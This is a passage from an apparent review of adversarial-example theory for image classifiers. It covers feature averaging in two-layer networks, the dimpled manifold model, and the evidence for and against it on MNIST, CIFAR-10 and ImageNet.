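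The theorem applies only to small datasets. Even if the images are exactly at right angles to one another, the number of images $m$ can be at most about a third of the number of input values $d$, or 261 images for MNIST's 784 pixels. Vardi and colleagues extended the theorem to larger datasets in which few images attain the smallest logit gap. They also found in experiments that the same perturbation reverses almost all the answers when there are many more images than input values.

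### Networks that average their features

Since convergence to a KKT point can be extremely slow, a theorem about the end point may have little relevance to the networks people actually train. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead analysed gradient descent after a finite number of steps. Their data form $k$ clusters whose centres are orthogonal vectors of length $\sqrt{d}$, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. The network has two layers and small random starting weights.

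They proved that each hidden unit learns an average of the cluster centres with nearly equal weights instead of specialising in one cluster. This confirmed a conjecture by Min and Vidal for their setting. An averaging network classifies the data well but can't withstand perturbations much larger than $\sqrt{d/k}$, while other networks can withstand perturbations proportional to $\sqrt{d}$.

A simplified case shows where the difference comes from. Let $d$ = 10,000 and $k$ = 100, with 50 clusters in each class, so that every centre has length 100. One unit sums the image's components along all the positive centres, and another sums those along all the negative centres. An attacker starts at a positive centre, subtracts a hundredth of every positive centre and adds a hundredth of every negative one. The first unit's value falls by half and the second's rises to the same value, so a perturbation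 of length 10 puts the image on the boundary. If each cluster had its own unit, which switched on only when the image was at least halfway to that cluster's centre, the attacker would need a perturbation of length 50.

The small changes add up, as they do across the pixels in the dot-product argument. The robust network avoids this because its thresholds filter out small changes. The less linear network is therefore safer here, as Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped, but gradient descent doesn't lead to it.

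Li and colleagues proposed finer labels as a remedy. They proved that a network trained to predict the cluster, not just the class, learns the clusters separately and is as robust as possible, up to a constant factor. They also reported averaging on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that more detailed labels improved robustness. It is less clear how much this remedy can help with photographs. A standard CIFAR-10 network already has to distinguish ten classes and is still vulnerable to adversarial examples, so the labels would have to single out the right features, which nobody has listed.

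### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed an explanation of how the boundary gets so close to the images. They start from the common view that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. We can picture the images as points on a horizontal sheet of paper in the middle of a room, with cats and dogs mixed together. Shamir and colleagues argue that a trained network does something easier than putting up the vertical walls we might expect between the groups.

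1. In the clinging phase, the boundary moves close to the whole sheet. Suppose it starts out above the sheet, so that the network calls every image there a cat. The dogs are wrong and pull the boundary down. The cats are already right and have little effect.
2. In the slower dimpling phase, the boundary bends slightly, so that it passes just below the dogs and stays just above the cats.

The first phase is a geometric form of the weaker version of stalling. The boundary moves toward correctly classified images because they contribute little to the weight updates. The model also gives a reason why the logits change quickly in the vertical direction, which the original stalling argument lacked. Steep logits let shallow dimples separate the classes, and shallow dimples are easier to learn. An attacker can then cross the boundary with a tiny step up or down. This step leaves the sheet, so the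 perturbation looks like noise rather than a dog.

Shamir and colleagues also used the model to reinterpret Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with relabelled adversarial images. The attack moves each cat image across the boundary to the dog side, and each dog image to the cat side. A new network trained on these images with their new labels has to bend its boundary back between the two groups, so the boundary ends up close to the first network's. The model thus explains why the new network classifies ordinary cats and dogs correctly, without needing a theory of features.

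Both phases were directly visible in two and three dimensions, but studying them for photographs required measurements. When a ResNet-50 was trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell rapidly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further. Mickisch and colleagues had instead seen the distance jump in the first epoch and then decline over a long period, and nobody has explained the difference. Neither curve shows whether the boundary is following a manifold.

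Shamir and colleagues estimated the data manifold with autoencoders and restricted PGD to it. The resulting perturbations were much longer than unrestricted ones and often made visual sense. For example, one added a circle at the top of a 7 to make a 9. Perturbations that had to leave the manifold were only 1% to 3% longer than unrestricted ones.

These results are weaker than they look, because almost any direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to a surface with few dimensions. For a random vector in $n$ dimensions, the whole vector is about $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as long as its part along a $k$-dimensional manifold. Shamir and colleagues made this comparison themselves:

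| Dataset | Input values | Dimensions of estimated manifold | Distance on the manifold, relative to unrestricted attack | Length of perturbation relative to its part on the manifold | The same ratio for a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

CIFAR-10 is the only dataset where the perturbations lie along the manifold less than a random vector would. On MNIST and ImageNet, they lie along it more. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an exception because a linear classifier can already handle it, but that doesn't explain the ImageNet result.

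The estimated manifolds are also crude. The autoencoders for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet each learned only two classes. CIFAR-10 images were on average 7.88 away from their reconstructions, but only about 0.3 away from their adversarial examples. A surface that far from an image may not show which directions are natural for that image. It may still be useful for predicting test accuracy, since Mouton found that margins measured along an approximate manifold do this better than other kinds of margin.

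Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe experiments that cast doubt on the idea that networks use directions with no information about the class. The experiments measured the distance to the boundary separately for coarse and fine image patterns. The boundary was close only for patterns that helped distinguish the classes, and very far for the rest. This favours non-robust features over clinging as an explanation, unless directions off the estimated manifold still carry faint but useful differences. Clinging also isn't needed to explain vulnerability off the manifold, because gradient descent can leave the random starting weights unchanged in directions where the data don't vary.

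Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main open problem for their model, and they hope that the shape of the manifold, which all networks share, will help solve it. But a shared manifold is not enough to explain transfer. In the picture of the sheet, the cat side might be above the sheet for one network and below it for another, depending on where their random boundaries started. A perturbation that pushes a cat across the first network's boundary would then move it further from the second's.
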